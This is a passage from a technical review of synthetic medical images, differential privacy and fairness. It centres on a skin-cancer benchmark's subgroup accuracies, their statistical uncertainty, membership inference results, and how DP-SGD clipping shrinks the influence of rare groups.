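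Andrey and colleagues let the score and tolerance depend on the context. Their definition can also be applied without a classifier, by comparing each group's synthetic records directly with its real ones, but the two approaches did not always agree in their experiments on census data. For a classifier, the safest course is to publish every subgroup's score before and after synthetic data replaces real data. Readers can then calculate all three measures and see which subgroups gained or lost.

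### How far a score can move by chance

The real-data baseline in Chung and colleagues' skin benchmark scored 75.7% on type VI skin. Other patients with the same skin type would have given a somewhat different figure. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent images, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of observed scores fall within two standard errors of the truth. For an accuracy of 0.757 the formula gives the following results.

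| Test images | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.078 | 60% to 91% |
| 50 | 0.061 | 64% to 88% |
| 100 | 0.043 | 67% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 73% to 78% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test images. Chung and colleagues' table of results by skin type has no image counts or error bars. Based on Sagers and colleagues' counts for two of the three cancers, the type VI group probably had at most a few dozen images. When images from the seven generators without differential privacy replaced the real ones, accuracy on type VI skin changed by at most 6.3 points in either direction. With so few images, chance could easily produce changes of that size.

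The formula fails for very small groups. If a classifier gets ten images out of ten right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is absurd. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses Wilson intervals, which avoid this problem. For ten out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but two photographs of the same lesion are not. If each patient contributes m images and the classifier's results on them have a correlation of r, then n images carry only as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.8, 100 photographs of 50 patients, two of each, are equivalent to about 56 independent ones.

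These formulas also give the size of test set a team needs. Suppose it has practically unlimited photographs of light skin and wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. With accuracy near 76%, it needs about 145 images of dark skin to detect a ten-point gap and about 580 to detect a five-point gap. If the two groups are the same size, each needs twice as many images. When the team compares sensitivity instead, only images that show cancer count toward these totals. With the 48 cancers on skin types V–VI in Diverse Dermatology Images, a team could expect to detect only gaps of about 17 points or more.

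### Testing two classifiers on the same patients

A team that wants to know what synthetic images did to one subgroup can get more from the same photographs. It can run the real-data baseline and the new classifier on the same patients and look only at the images on which they disagree. If the new classifier alone is right on b images and the baseline alone is right on c, the change in accuracy is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about

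√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the baseline classifies 38 of 50 dark-skin images correctly and the new classifier 42. If each was tested on a different set of 50 patients, the eight-point improvement has a standard error of 8.0 points. If both were tested on the same 50 and disagreed on eight images, with the new classifier right on six and the baseline on two, the standard error is 5.5 points. It is smaller because difficult images lower both scores, so their effect mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

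Even so, the 95% range for the change runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of 19. If the two classifiers were equally good, the eight images they disagree on would split at least as unevenly as six to two 29% of the time. With five disagreements or fewer, no split could be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A result like this neither shows that synthetic images help people with dark skin nor rules out a small loss. To claim that replacing real images with synthetic ones does no serious harm, the team has to decide how large a loss would be serious and show that the range excludes it.

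Measuring disparate impact also requires measuring the change for another group. The groups contain different people, so the variances of the two estimated changes add. If the change on light skin has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between the two changes has a standard error of √(5.5² + 1.5²), or about 5.7 points. Almost all of that error comes from the dark-skin images, so collecting more photographs of light skin would hardly reduce it.

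Researchers often train a classifier several times from different random starting points and report the average with its spread. The spread shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on the choice of test patients, because every run is tested on the same ones. Suppose that every run classifies 60% of patients correctly, every run misclassifies another 10%, and the remaining 30% are classified correctly half the time. Average accuracy is 75%. With 50 test patients, the standard error is about 6.1 points for a single run and 4.7 points for the average of infinitely many runs. The remaining 4.7 points come from which 50 patients were drawn. Five runs can therefore have nearly identical scores and all be wrong by about the same amount.

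### Gaps that appear by chance

Chance tends to make the measured fairness gap too large. Some group will always score highest and another lowest, even if the classifier serves all groups equally well. In simulations, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022, *De-biasing "bias" measurement*) found that six common summaries of group differences, including the gap, were all too large on average, especially when groups were small. If a classifier were exactly 75% accurate on all six Fitzpatrick types and the test had 50 images of each, the average gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring types would be about 15 percentage points. With 500 images of each, it would be about five.

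Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of the scores across the K groups and subtracting the part that chance would produce. For observed scores Yₖ on nₖ people, that part is

(1/K) × Σ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ

Researchers who use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the test images at random many times, need a further correction because the redrawing adds its own noise. In a simulation of 100 groups with identical true performance, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never included the true value, zero, while the fully corrected intervals included it more than 99% of the time. Lum and colleagues also tried both kinds of interval on the census records that Xu, Zhang and colleagues used for FairGAN. The ordinary intervals showed clear differences in sensitivity between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included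 zero.

Lum and colleagues point out that a team might respond to a false gap between groups by retraining its classifier under a fairness constraint, which could lower performance for every group.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) suggests counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. A gap with a 95% interval of 3 to 21 points counts as 3 points, and a gap whose interval includes zero counts as zero. This guards against false alarms, but a small group's interval is nearly always wide, so a serious disadvantage for people with type VI skin could repeatedly count as zero. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which supplied the method for calculating those intervals, describes a "no-power" zone in which a group is too small for the test to detect discrimination, however large the observed gap. In one of its examples, a system rejects half of all people,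 and the test would find discrimination against a subgroup of ten only if at least nine were rejected. A group in the no-power zone needs more data, and a report should call its result unresolved rather than fair.

Checking many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies the Bonferroni correction, which in effect divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This correction also makes real gaps harder to detect, so it is better for a team to choose the few comparisons it cares about before it sees the results.

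Published improvements in fairness can be much smaller than their uncertainty. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that pretraining a chest X-ray classifier on synthetic images reduced the fairness gap by 5.5%, from 0.110 (95% interval 0.084 to 0.137) to 0.104 (0.084 to 0.123). These intervals alone give little reason to think that the gap shrank, though an interval for the change itself might be narrower than they suggest if both classifiers were tested on the same images.

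### Can synthetic patients fill the shortage?

A generator that can make training images of melanoma on dark skin can also make test images, as many as anyone wants. With enough of them the standard error almost disappears. But the score then settles on the classifier's accuracy on the generator's pictures, which may differ from its accuracy on patients. If b is that difference, the typical error of the synthetic test is given by

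error² = b² + p(1 − p)/n

and only the second term shrinks as the test grows. For a classifier that is right 75.7% of the time, a large synthetic test beats 30 real photographs if b is below about eight points. Against 1,000 real photographs, b would have to be below 1.4 points. Synthetic test images should therefore be most useful for rare groups, provided that the generator represents those groups well. That is a demanding condition, since it has had few examples of them to learn from.

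Watanabe and colleagues tried this with melanoma. They trained a diffusion model on about 500,000 images from the ISIC archive, then requested 850 melanomas for each of 96 combinations of sex, age group and Fitzpatrick type, 81,600 in all. They ran three public classifiers on these images and on real melanomas from MILK10k. The table gives each classifier's sensitivity for men and women, and for the skin types with the highest and lowest scores.

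| Classifier | Sex, real images | Sex, synthetic images | Skin type, real images | Skin type, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | Men 24%, women 18% | Men 6%, women 5% | II 30%, I 13% | III 6%, IV 3% |
| MelaNet | Men 63%, women 54% | Men 67%, women 66% | I 69%, V 35% | VI 70%, IV 57% |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Women 53%, men 37% | Women 53%, men 43% | III 46%, I 31% | VI 52%, IV 39% |

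Each of the three classifiers performed better for the same sex on synthetic images as on real ones, but every gap between the sexes was smaller on the synthetic images. MelaNet's gap was nine points on real melanomas and one point on synthetic ones.

Watanabe and colleagues report that the trends agree for skin type too. The classifiers do rank in the same order on real and synthetic images, with MelaNet first and DeepGuide last, but the best- and worst-served skin types differ between the two sets for every classifier. Someone using the synthetic test to find out which patients MelaNet fails would have picked type IV, while the real images pointed to type V.

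The problem may lie in the real images as much as in the synthetic ones. All three classifiers' scores on real type I melanomas are exact multiples of one-sixteenth, as they would be if the test had only 16 such images. MelaNet's 69% would then have a standard error of about 12 points. The skin-type labels in MILK10k and in the synthetic images are also in doubt. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether synthetic patients can reveal poor performance on dark skin.

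The synthetic images failed most clearly on age. As Watanabe and colleagues added test images, MelaNet's sensitivity on real and synthetic images settled at similar levels for sex and skin type, but not for age. The generator's images were also least realistic for the youngest age groups, which were the rarest in its training data, and this is a general difficulty with using synthetic patients for rare groups.

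DeepGuide detected only about one in twenty synthetic melanomas. When sensitivity is that low, it can hardly differ between subgroups, and Watanabe and colleagues advise checking that a classifier performs reasonably on synthetic images before comparing subgroups. They also found that testing on synthetic images was more reliable when the classifier and the generator were trained on data from the same source, which limits its value as an independent check. Every synthetic image showed a melanoma, so the test could not measure false alarms.

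### Two audits on chest scans

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) compared a synthetic test set with a small and a large real one. The classifier was used to detect COVID-19 in chest CT scans, which consist of many cross-sectional images, or slices, for each patient. The small real set had 16,761 slices from 187 patients and represented what a hospital might have. Results on the large set, which had 71,037 slices from 746 other patients, were taken as the truth. The synthetic set matched the large one in size and in its mix of ages and sexes.

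They scored each combination of sex and age band by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions match diagnoses. They then used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, to check whether each test ranked the subgroups in the same order as the large real set. They could compare seven of the ten subgroups. The correlation was 1.00 for the synthetic test (95% interval 0.93 to 1.00) and 0.61 for the small real test (0.29 to 0.68).

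The size of the errors depended on how many real images a subgroup had. In subgroups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the synthetic test's scores were off by 0.081 on average and the small real set's by 0.183. Above 1,500 slices, the error was 0.178 for the synthetic test and 0.070 for the real one. This pattern is expected if the synthetic test is biased and the real one has too few images in some subgroups. The 1,500 threshold does not carry over to photographs, because the small set has about 90 slices per patient, so 1,500 slices may come from fewer than 20 people.

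The comparison has a serious flaw. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their generator on 62,829 slices that they had set aside from the classifier's training data. They later pooled these with 24,969 others and divided the pool into the large and small real test sets, so at least 46,068 of the large set's 71,037 slices (65%) must have been among the generator's training images. If a few patients in a small subgroup were unusually hard to diagnose, the generator could have reproduced their peculiarities in the synthetic test set. The synthetic test would then agree with the large real set, which served as the "truth", because both reflected the same patients. The small real set had no such advantage because it shared no patients with the large one.

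Because of the overlap, the experiment shows only that the generator preserved the order of the subgroups in data it had mostly seen. That could help a hospital that wants outsiders to test classifiers without giving them access to its scans. The experiment does not show that synthetic patients predict performance on new patients better than a small real test does. A hospital with 62,829 spare slices for training a generator could also have tested the classifier directly on those slices.

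The same group ran a cleaner test on chest X-rays in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026). They kept a reference set of 28,174 real images out of all training and model selection for both the generator and the classifier. They then divided patients by age, sex and race, and compared AUROC estimates from a synthetic test set and a small real one for 27 of the resulting subgroups. In the nine rarest subgroups, where the real test set had between 6 and 47 images each, the average error was 0.023 for the synthetic test and 0.074 for the real one. In the nine largest, it was 0.038 for the synthetic test and 0.010 for the real one.

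A small test set of real images can be badly misleading. For Asian women aged 60 to 80, 51 real images gave an AUROC of 0.878, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.93. The reference set of 211 images gave 0.783, well below that interval. The synthetic estimate was 0.777, close to the reference value.

This is much better evidence that synthetic patients can help with rare groups, although it comes from a single classifier. The reference scores were also uncertain, with 95% intervals that averaged 0.095 wide in the nine rarest subgroups, so an error of 0.023 is too small to measure reliably. The synthetic test was also far less accurate for results that depend on a threshold. In a comparison of whole test sets, its estimate of the share of ill patients classified as healthy was off by almost ten percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using synthetic tests alongside real ones and still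 require real patients for final validation.

Their generator learned what disease looks like from tens of thousands of X-rays, and could combine what it had learned separately about age, sex and race. The hospital in the example has only thirty photographs of dark skin, and any used to train the generator cannot also be used to test it independently. If the hospital keeps fifteen for testing, the standard error for an accuracy near 76% is 11 percentage points, and only fifteen photographs remain for training the generator.

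## Replacing private skin photographs with synthetic ones

Chung and colleagues' benchmark, presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, is the published experiment closest to the hospital's situation. They replaced 924 photographs of skin cancers with synthetic images made in nine ways and compared the resulting classifiers on light and dark skin. They concluded that, on average, accuracy for people with the darkest skin fell less with synthetic images than with DP-SGD training on the real photographs. However, that average combines methods that have a formal privacy guarantee with methods that have none, and the scores for the darkest skin come from very few photographs.

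### How the benchmark worked

The classifier's task was to distinguish three cancers: basal cell carcinoma, melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The set contained no harmless lesions, so the task did not include detecting whether a patient had cancer.

Chung and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation. They split the photographs in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. So they trained each generator on roughly 462 photographs, and most of the classifiers on about three times as many synthetic images. For comparison, they trained the same network on the real photographs, once normally and several times with DP-SGD at different privacy budgets.

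Five of the nine methods are generators of the kinds described earlier: a GAN, a variational autoencoder (VAE), a diffusion model trained from scratch, and two adaptations of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one by LoRA and one by textual inversion. The other four work as follows.

- **Data condensation** does without a generator. It adjusts the pixels of a set of synthetic images directly until a neural network's internal features for them match, on average, its features for the real photographs. The aim is to compress a dataset, so the synthetic set is smaller than the real one, here 50% to 90% of its size.
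- **SMP-LoRA** adds an opponent to LoRA. While the generator learns to make good images, a second model tries to work out which photographs it was trained on, and the generator's training penalises it when that model succeeds. This is a defence against a particular attack and gives no mathematical guarantee.
- **DP-LDM** fine-tunes Stable Diffusion with DP-SGD, but only its attention modules, the parts that relate different regions of the image to one another and to the text. Training fewer weights means adding less noise in total.
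- **DP-Sinkhorn** trains a smaller generator under differential privacy. It compares a batch of synthetic images with a batch of real ones by the Sinkhorn divergence, roughly the cost of rearranging one batch into the other, and trains the generator to reduce that cost.

Chung and colleagues tried five settings of each method and picked the one with the best balance of accuracy and resistance to attack. They appear to have made this choice using the same two folds that supply the reported scores, which would slightly inflate the synthetic methods' scores. LoRA's overall accuracy, for example, ranged from 72.0% to 74.6% across its five settings.

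### Accuracy on light and dark skin

Chung and colleagues checked for disparate impact by comparing Fitzpatrick type II, the most common type in the collection, with type VI, the rarest. The table gives accuracy in per cent and changes from the real-data baseline in percentage points.

| Training | Overall | Type II | Change | Type VI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images (baseline) | 73.4 | 71.2 | – | 75.7 | – |
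| DP-SGD, ε = 10 | 55.2 | 54.3 | −16.9 | 57.0 | −18.7 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 100 | 67.1 | 64.9 | −6.3 | 64.8 | −10.9 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 5,000 | 69.5 | 67.9 | −3.3 | 66.6 | −9.1 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 7,000 | 71.7 | 70.2 | −1.0 | 78.3 | +2.6 |
| GAN | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.1 | 79.8 | +4.1 |
| VAE | 70.6 | 66.1 | −5.1 | 82.0 | +6.3 |
| Diffusion from scratch | 68.1 | 64.8 | −6.4 | 69.8 | −5.9 |
| LoRA | 74.0 | 72.2 | +1.0 | 75.3 | −0.4 |
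| Textual inversion | 71.5 | 68.5 | −2.7 | 77.4 | +1.7 |
| Data condensation | 71.2 | 67.3 | −3.9 | 71.9 | −3.8 |
| SMP-LoRA | 74.2 | 72.6 | +1.4 | 82.0 | +6.3 |
| DP-LDM | 71.6 | 69.2 | −2.0 | 71.1 | −4.6 |
| DP-Sinkhorn | 56.7 | 52.3 | −18.9 | 53.3 | −22.4 |

The results in the overall column are the most secure. Classifiers trained only on LoRA or SMP-LoRA images were about as accurate as the baseline, and the test set of 924 photographs is large enough to make a big loss of accuracy unlikely. If two classifiers disagreed on a quarter of the photographs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 1.6 percentage points. For this task at least, a team that never sees a real photograph can train a classifier nearly as accurate overall as the hospital's own.

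The claim about dark skin depends on averages over the nine rows. With DP-SGD, accuracy fell by an average of 6.9 points on type II and 9.0 points on type VI. With synthetic images, Chung and colleagues report average losses of 4.9 points on type II and 2.1 on type VI. (The type II rows average 4.6 points, but this small error does not affect the argument.) So accuracy appeared to fall more on dark skin than on light skin with DP-SGD, and less with synthetic images.

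Other fairness measures lead to different conclusions. Type VI already scored higher than type II at baseline, so a method that helps type VI and harms type II widens the gap. With the VAE's images, the gap grew from 4.5 points to 15.9. DP-SGD at ε = 100 produced the most equal scores in the table, 64.9% and 64.8%, but both were well below the baseline. Only LoRA and SMP-LoRA improved the lower of the two scores, by one point or slightly more.

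### Separating the methods that carry a guarantee

Seven of the nine synthetic methods have no formal privacy guarantee. Averaging them separately from DP-LDM and DP-Sinkhorn changes the picture.

| Rows averaged | Type II | Type VI |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on real images, four budgets | −6.9 | −9.0 |
| All nine synthetic methods | −4.6 | −2.1 |
| Seven synthetic methods without a guarantee | −3.0 | +1.2 |
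| DP-LDM and DP-Sinkhorn | −10.5 | −13.5 |
| All synthetic methods except DP-Sinkhorn | −2.9 | +0.5 |

The favourable result for dark skin comes entirely from the methods without a differential privacy guarantee. DP-LDM and DP-Sinkhorn both lost more accuracy on type VI than on type II, and so did DP-SGD on average. Together, DP-LDM and DP-Sinkhorn also lost more than DP-SGD on both skin types. A hospital that needs differential privacy therefore cannot rely on the average over all nine methods.

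But an average of two methods is a poor summary too, because DP-Sinkhorn did much worse than DP-LDM. Its images lacked visual coherence, and its classifier's accuracy was close to that of DP-SGD at ε = 10. Without DP-Sinkhorn, the average change on type VI is a gain of 0.5 points rather than a loss of 2.1. DP-LDM lost 2.0 points on light skin and 4.6 on dark, less than DP-SGD lost at three of its four privacy budgets.

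The privacy budgets also differ. The DP-SGD average includes ε = 10 and ε = 7,000, while the overall accuracies of the two private generators correspond to the scores that Chung and colleagues list elsewhere for ε = 250 (DP-LDM) and ε = 500 (DP-Sinkhorn). None of these is a strong guarantee, and at ε = 250 the factor e^ε has 109 digits. Dropping the strictest DP-SGD row would reduce the average DP-SGD losses to 3.5 and 5.8 points, so the size of the contrast between DP-SGD and synthesis depends a good deal on which budgets the table includes.

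Chung and colleagues ran all three private methods at matching budgets on the skin photographs and two other collections, but reported only overall scores for these runs. One of the other collections contained 2,000 CelebA photographs, eight each of 250 people, labelled for sex, smiling and youth. The other contained 2,000 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset, divided equally among three conditions and no finding.

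| Images and score | ε | DP-SGD | DP-LDM | DP-Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, accuracy | 10 | 0.552 | 0.711 | 0.528 |
| Skin, accuracy | 100 | 0.671 | 0.705 | 0.566 |
| Faces, F1 | 10 | 0.798 | 0.816 | 0.789 |
| Faces, F1 | 100 | 0.859 | 0.824 | 0.799 |
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | 10 | 0.529 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | 100 | 0.547 | 0.678 | 0.640 |

The overall results support private synthetic data more strongly than the skin-type averages do. At ε = 10, DP-LDM beat DP-SGD by 16 points on skin images and by a similar margin on chest X-rays, where DP-SGD barely did better than guessing. On faces, DP-LDM had a small lead at ε = 10 but fell behind DP-SGD at ε = 100. DP-Sinkhorn beat DP-SGD only on chest X-rays. These results don't show which groups benefit, since the 16-point advantage on skin images could be larger or smaller for type VI.

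DP-LDM's accuracy on skin images also hardly depended on its privacy budget. It was 71.1% at ε = 10 and 72.0% at ε = 500, although the stricter budget requires much more noise. One plausible reason is that Stable Diffusion already contained most of what the classifier needed, so the private photographs added little. Prompting the unmodified public model with the names of the three cancers and training a classifier on the resulting images would test this, but the benchmark doesn't include that comparison. If that classifier also scored about 70%, the outside team wouldn't need the hospital's photographs, which would remove the privacy problem.

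Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also an old model now, but a newer one might not help. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on images from text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 and tested them on real images. They report a "surprising performance regression", even though the models' pictures are visually stunning. Their work concerns general image recognition, so it doesn't show how a newer model adapted to skin photographs would perform.

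### How many photographs of type VI skin?

The number of type VI photographs is unreported, but it can be at most about 61, the number of type VI images of malignant conditions in the parent collection, Fitzpatrick17k. Groh and colleagues counted 2,263 images of malignant conditions there, of which 2.7% show type VI. Those 2,263 images include cancers the benchmark left out. If type VI made up the same share of the 924 photographs, there would be about 25. The same calculation gives about 300 for type II.

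The baseline's 75.7% on type VI has a standard error of 8.6 points with 25 photographs and 5.5 points with 61. The largest gain in the table, 6.3 points for the VAE and SMP-LoRA, amounts to one or two more correct answers out of 25, or about four out of 61.

Testing every classifier on the same photographs makes the comparison more precise, but still not precise enough to establish a gain on type VI skin. In the case most favorable to SMP-LoRA, there are 61 photographs, and its classifier corrected four of the baseline's mistakes without making any new ones. Four disagreements are too few for statistical significance, so none of the type VI gains in the table could be significant, whatever the exact count.

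The DP-SGD rows show how much accuracy can vary by chance. Between ε = 5,000 and ε = 7,000, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on type II and by 11.7 points on type VI, although the amount of noise in training can differ only modestly between these two privacy budgets and neither offers meaningful protection. The rise on type VI is almost twice the largest gain that any synthetic method achieved on that skin type.

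Averaging over methods does little to fix this because the rows share their test photographs and a single baseline. If the baseline had classified one fewer of 25 type VI photographs correctly, DP-SGD's average accuracy loss on dark skin would drop from 9.0 points to 5.0. That is less than its loss on light skin, so the evidence that DP-SGD harms the minority more would disappear. With 61 type VI photographs, the baseline would have to get two fewer right for that evidence to disappear.

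The comparison between skin types is even weaker. The VAE had the largest difference in the table between its two changes, 11.4 points in favour of dark skin. If its classifier and the baseline disagreed on a quarter of the photographs, that difference would have a standard error of about 10 points with 25 type VI photographs and 7 points with 61. So even this result is compatible with either no disparate impact or a large one.

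A few differences are unlikely to be chance. DP-Sinkhorn and DP-SGD at ε = 10 each lost about 17 to 19 points on type II, or 50 or more of 300 photographs, and a similar amount on type VI. Heavy privacy noise almost certainly made the classifier worse for everyone, but we can't tell from these photographs whether it made it even worse for people with dark skin.

Pooling types V and VI would have helped, since it roughly triples the number of basal and squamous cell carcinomas on dark skin, by Sagers and colleagues' counts. No replication of the skin-type comparison appears to have been published as of December 2026, but one would not be hard to do. Chung and colleagues have released their code, images and lists of the photographs in each split, so anyone can count the type VI images, rerun the methods and publish intervals for all six skin types.

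### Why dark skin started ahead

Oddly, the baseline did better on the rarest skin type than on the most common one. Chance alone could explain the 4.5-point lead, since its standard error is between 6 and 9 points. Another likely cause is the mix of cancers. In Sagers and colleagues' counts for all of Fitzpatrick17k, squamous cell carcinoma makes up 77% of the basal and squamous cell carcinomas on type VI skin but only 54% of those on type II.

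A classifier that recognised 80% of squamous cell carcinomas and 62% of basal cell carcinomas on skin of any colour would score 76% on type VI and 72% on type II, leaving melanoma aside. Those scores are almost exactly the baseline's, but the classifier would be no better at identifying either cancer on dark skin. A program that ignored the photograph and always answered "squamous cell carcinoma" would score 77% on type VI.

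This could also explain some of the changes. If the VAE's blurry images made the classifier predict squamous cell carcinoma more often, its accuracy would rise on type VI and fall on type II, which is what happened. The gain would not help a patient with dark skin and a basal cell carcinoma. Accuracy for each cancer within each skin type would reveal such a shift, but Chung and colleagues report only overall accuracy for each skin type.

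The lead is less surprising given earlier work on the same collection. When Groh and colleagues trained a classifier on a random 80% or so of the images to recognise all 114 conditions, it was right on 28.9% of type V images, 16.9% of type II and 15.5% of type VI, with no consistent trend from light to dark. When they trained only on types I and II, accuracy did fall as skin got darker, from 15.9% on type III to 10.1% on type V and 9.0% on type VI. Leaving a skin type out of training seems to have a clearer effect here than including only a few examples of it, though the conditions also vary with skin type in these tests.

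The duplicates that Abhishek and colleagues found in Fitzpatrick17k add to the uncertainty. The type VI score is based on 25 test photographs, so a duplicate of just one of them in the training half could raise the score by four points.

### What the attacks could detect

Chung and colleagues compared the methods' privacy mainly using two membership inference attacks. In the first, the attacker has the synthetic images and checks how closely any of them resembles a given photograph. In the second, the attacker has only the classifier and checks how small its error is on that photograph.

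The table shows the share of training photographs each attack identified when it was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the other photographs as training photographs. Random guessing would identify 1%. The settings match the accuracies by skin type.

| Method | Attack on the images | Attack on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real images (baseline) | 100% | 5.6% |
| GAN | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| VAE | 10.1% | 5.8% |
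| Diffusion from scratch | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| LoRA | 9.8% | 4.4% |
| Textual inversion | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Data condensation | 24.8% | 5.1% |
| SMP-LoRA | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| DP-LDM | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| DP-Sinkhorn | 3.6% | 1.7% |

Publishing synthetic images was far safer than publishing the photographs themselves, but how much safer depended greatly on the method. Data condensation revealed a quarter of the training photographs, and two-thirds when the condensed set was 90% as large as the real one. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* also found vast differences in privacy among four ways of training with synthetic data, including condensation and diffusion models.

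Releasing only the classifier was safer for skin photographs in every row, but the synthetic methods then had little advantage over the baseline. Chung and colleagues write that LoRA and SMP-LoRA offer significantly better privacy than the baseline on this test. Their figures are 4.4% for LoRA, 5.9% for SMP-LoRA and 5.6% for the baseline, so SMP-LoRA did slightly worse, and LoRA's lead is smaller than the variation between folds. The measure is also coarse. With at most about 462 photographs outside the training set, 1% is fewer than five, and the result can depend on where those few fall. That may be why DP-SGD scored 5.6% at ε = 10, the same as no protection, but 2.4% at the looser ε = 100.

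The AUROC of the attack would be a more stable measure because it uses every threshold. But for attacks on the classifier, Chung and colleagues list AUROC values for the synthetic methods on skin that match those for faces to three decimal places. Independent experiments on different images would not produce identical values, so at least one column is probably a copying error.

The trade-off differed again on the other two collections. For faces, the baseline reached an F1 of 0.886, condensation 0.883, and LoRA 0.872 at its best setting. At that setting, the attack on LoRA's images identified 8.7% of the training photographs, and the attack on its classifier identified 1.2%. For faces, Chung and colleagues give no results by skin tone or other subgroup, so LoRA's overall loss of 0.014 could hide a larger loss for some people. Each person also appears in eight photographs, so an ε of 10 per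 photograph could amount to 80 per person.

Chest X-rays look much alike, and for them releasing the classifier was often riskier than releasing the synthetic images. With one setting of LoRA, the attack on the images identified 15.3% of the training X-rays, while the attack on the classifier identified 40.6%. SMP-LoRA reached the highest AUROC of any method, 0.751 against 0.692 for the baseline, but it also had some of the worst leakage. At the setting with that AUROC, the attack on the images identified 94.2% of the training X-rays. SMP-LoRA's training defends against attackers who examine the generator's errors, but an attacker can also compare pictures. A hospital that had tested only the first kind of attack would have published images close to its patients' X-rays.

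Average rates can also hide a few patients whose privacy is poorly protected. For a third attack, Chung and colleagues gave some training photographs (100, for example) the wrong label in some models and the right one in others, then checked whether the classifier's answers revealed which label it had learned. Mislabelled photographs are hard to learn except by memorising them, so they stand in for unusual patients. Textual inversion and LoRA leaked less than ordinary training on real images. Chung and colleagues suggest that making three varied images from each photograph dilutes its distinctive features, though they did not test other numbers. The attack takes a lot of computation, and they ran it on only three of the nine methods.

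None of the attack results are broken down by skin type. If 24 of the 924 photographs show type VI skin, an attack could identify every one of those in the training half and the overall rate would rise by less than three percentage points.

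## Why privacy noise can cost some groups more than others

Chung and colleagues' benchmark had too few photographs of type VI skin to show whether differential privacy reduces accuracy more for dark-skinned patients than for others. Experiments with larger test sets show that it often reduces accuracy more for rare groups. The arithmetic of DP-SGD explains much of this difference, and it is the same whether a hospital trains a classifier or a generator.

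### How clipping shrinks a small group's influence

At each step, DP-SGD caps the length of every image's gradient, sums the gradients, and adds noise to the sum. Suppose a batch contains 240 images from a majority group and 16 from a minority. The network already classifies most of the majority images correctly, so their gradients have a length of only 0.5. It still makes large errors on the minority images, whose gradients have a length of 4. For simplicity, assume all the gradients within a group point the same way.

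Without clipping, the majority contributes 240 × 0.5 = 120 and the minority 16 × 4 = 64, which is 35% of the total. A clipping limit of 1 doesn't change the majority's gradients, which are already shorter than that. It cuts each of the minority's gradients from 4 to 1, so they contribute 16, or 12% of the total. Clipping therefore removes three-quarters of the minority's contribution before the algorithm adds any noise.

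The noise is proportional to the limit and has the same typical size in every direction. The table assumes a noise setting of σ = 1.

| Limit | Majority's total | Minority's total | Minority's share | Typical noise in any one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 120 | 64 | 35% | 0 |
| 1 | 120 | 16 | 12% | 1 |
| 4 | 120 | 64 | 35% | 4 |

With a limit of 1, the majority's total is 120 times the noise, but the minority's is only 16 times. Raising the limit to 4 restores the minority's share but also quadruples the noise, so the minority's signal is no clearer. Its total is still 16 times the noise, while the majority's falls to 30 times.

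Real gradients within a group point in different directions and partly cancel, which weakens the signal further. The signal also depends on how many minority images are in the batch. In the hospital's collection, a random batch of 256 photographs would include eight or nine of dark skin, and with a limit of 1, their gradients could contribute at most eight or nine to the sum.

### Where the finding comes from

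In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) were the first to report this effect in neural networks trained with DP-SGD. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 to classify faces as male or female, using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP-SGD reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones.

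The design makes it hard to attribute the difference to skin tone. The lighter faces came from one public collection and the darker faces from another, so the two groups may also have differed in lighting, cropping and image quality. The test set had 5,000 images in the same proportions, so it included only about 83 darker faces. At an accuracy of 85%, a score on 83 faces has a standard error of about four percentage points.

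Their experiments with handwritten digits are more convincing because the rare group differed from the others only in ways they controlled. They cut the number of 8s in the standard MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500, kept about 6,000 of each of the other digits, and switched clipping and noise on and off.

| Training | Accuracy on 2s (common) | Accuracy on 8s (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 99% | 97% |
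| Clipping only | – | 93% |
| Noise only | – | 93% |
| Both (ε = 6.23) | 98% | 77% |

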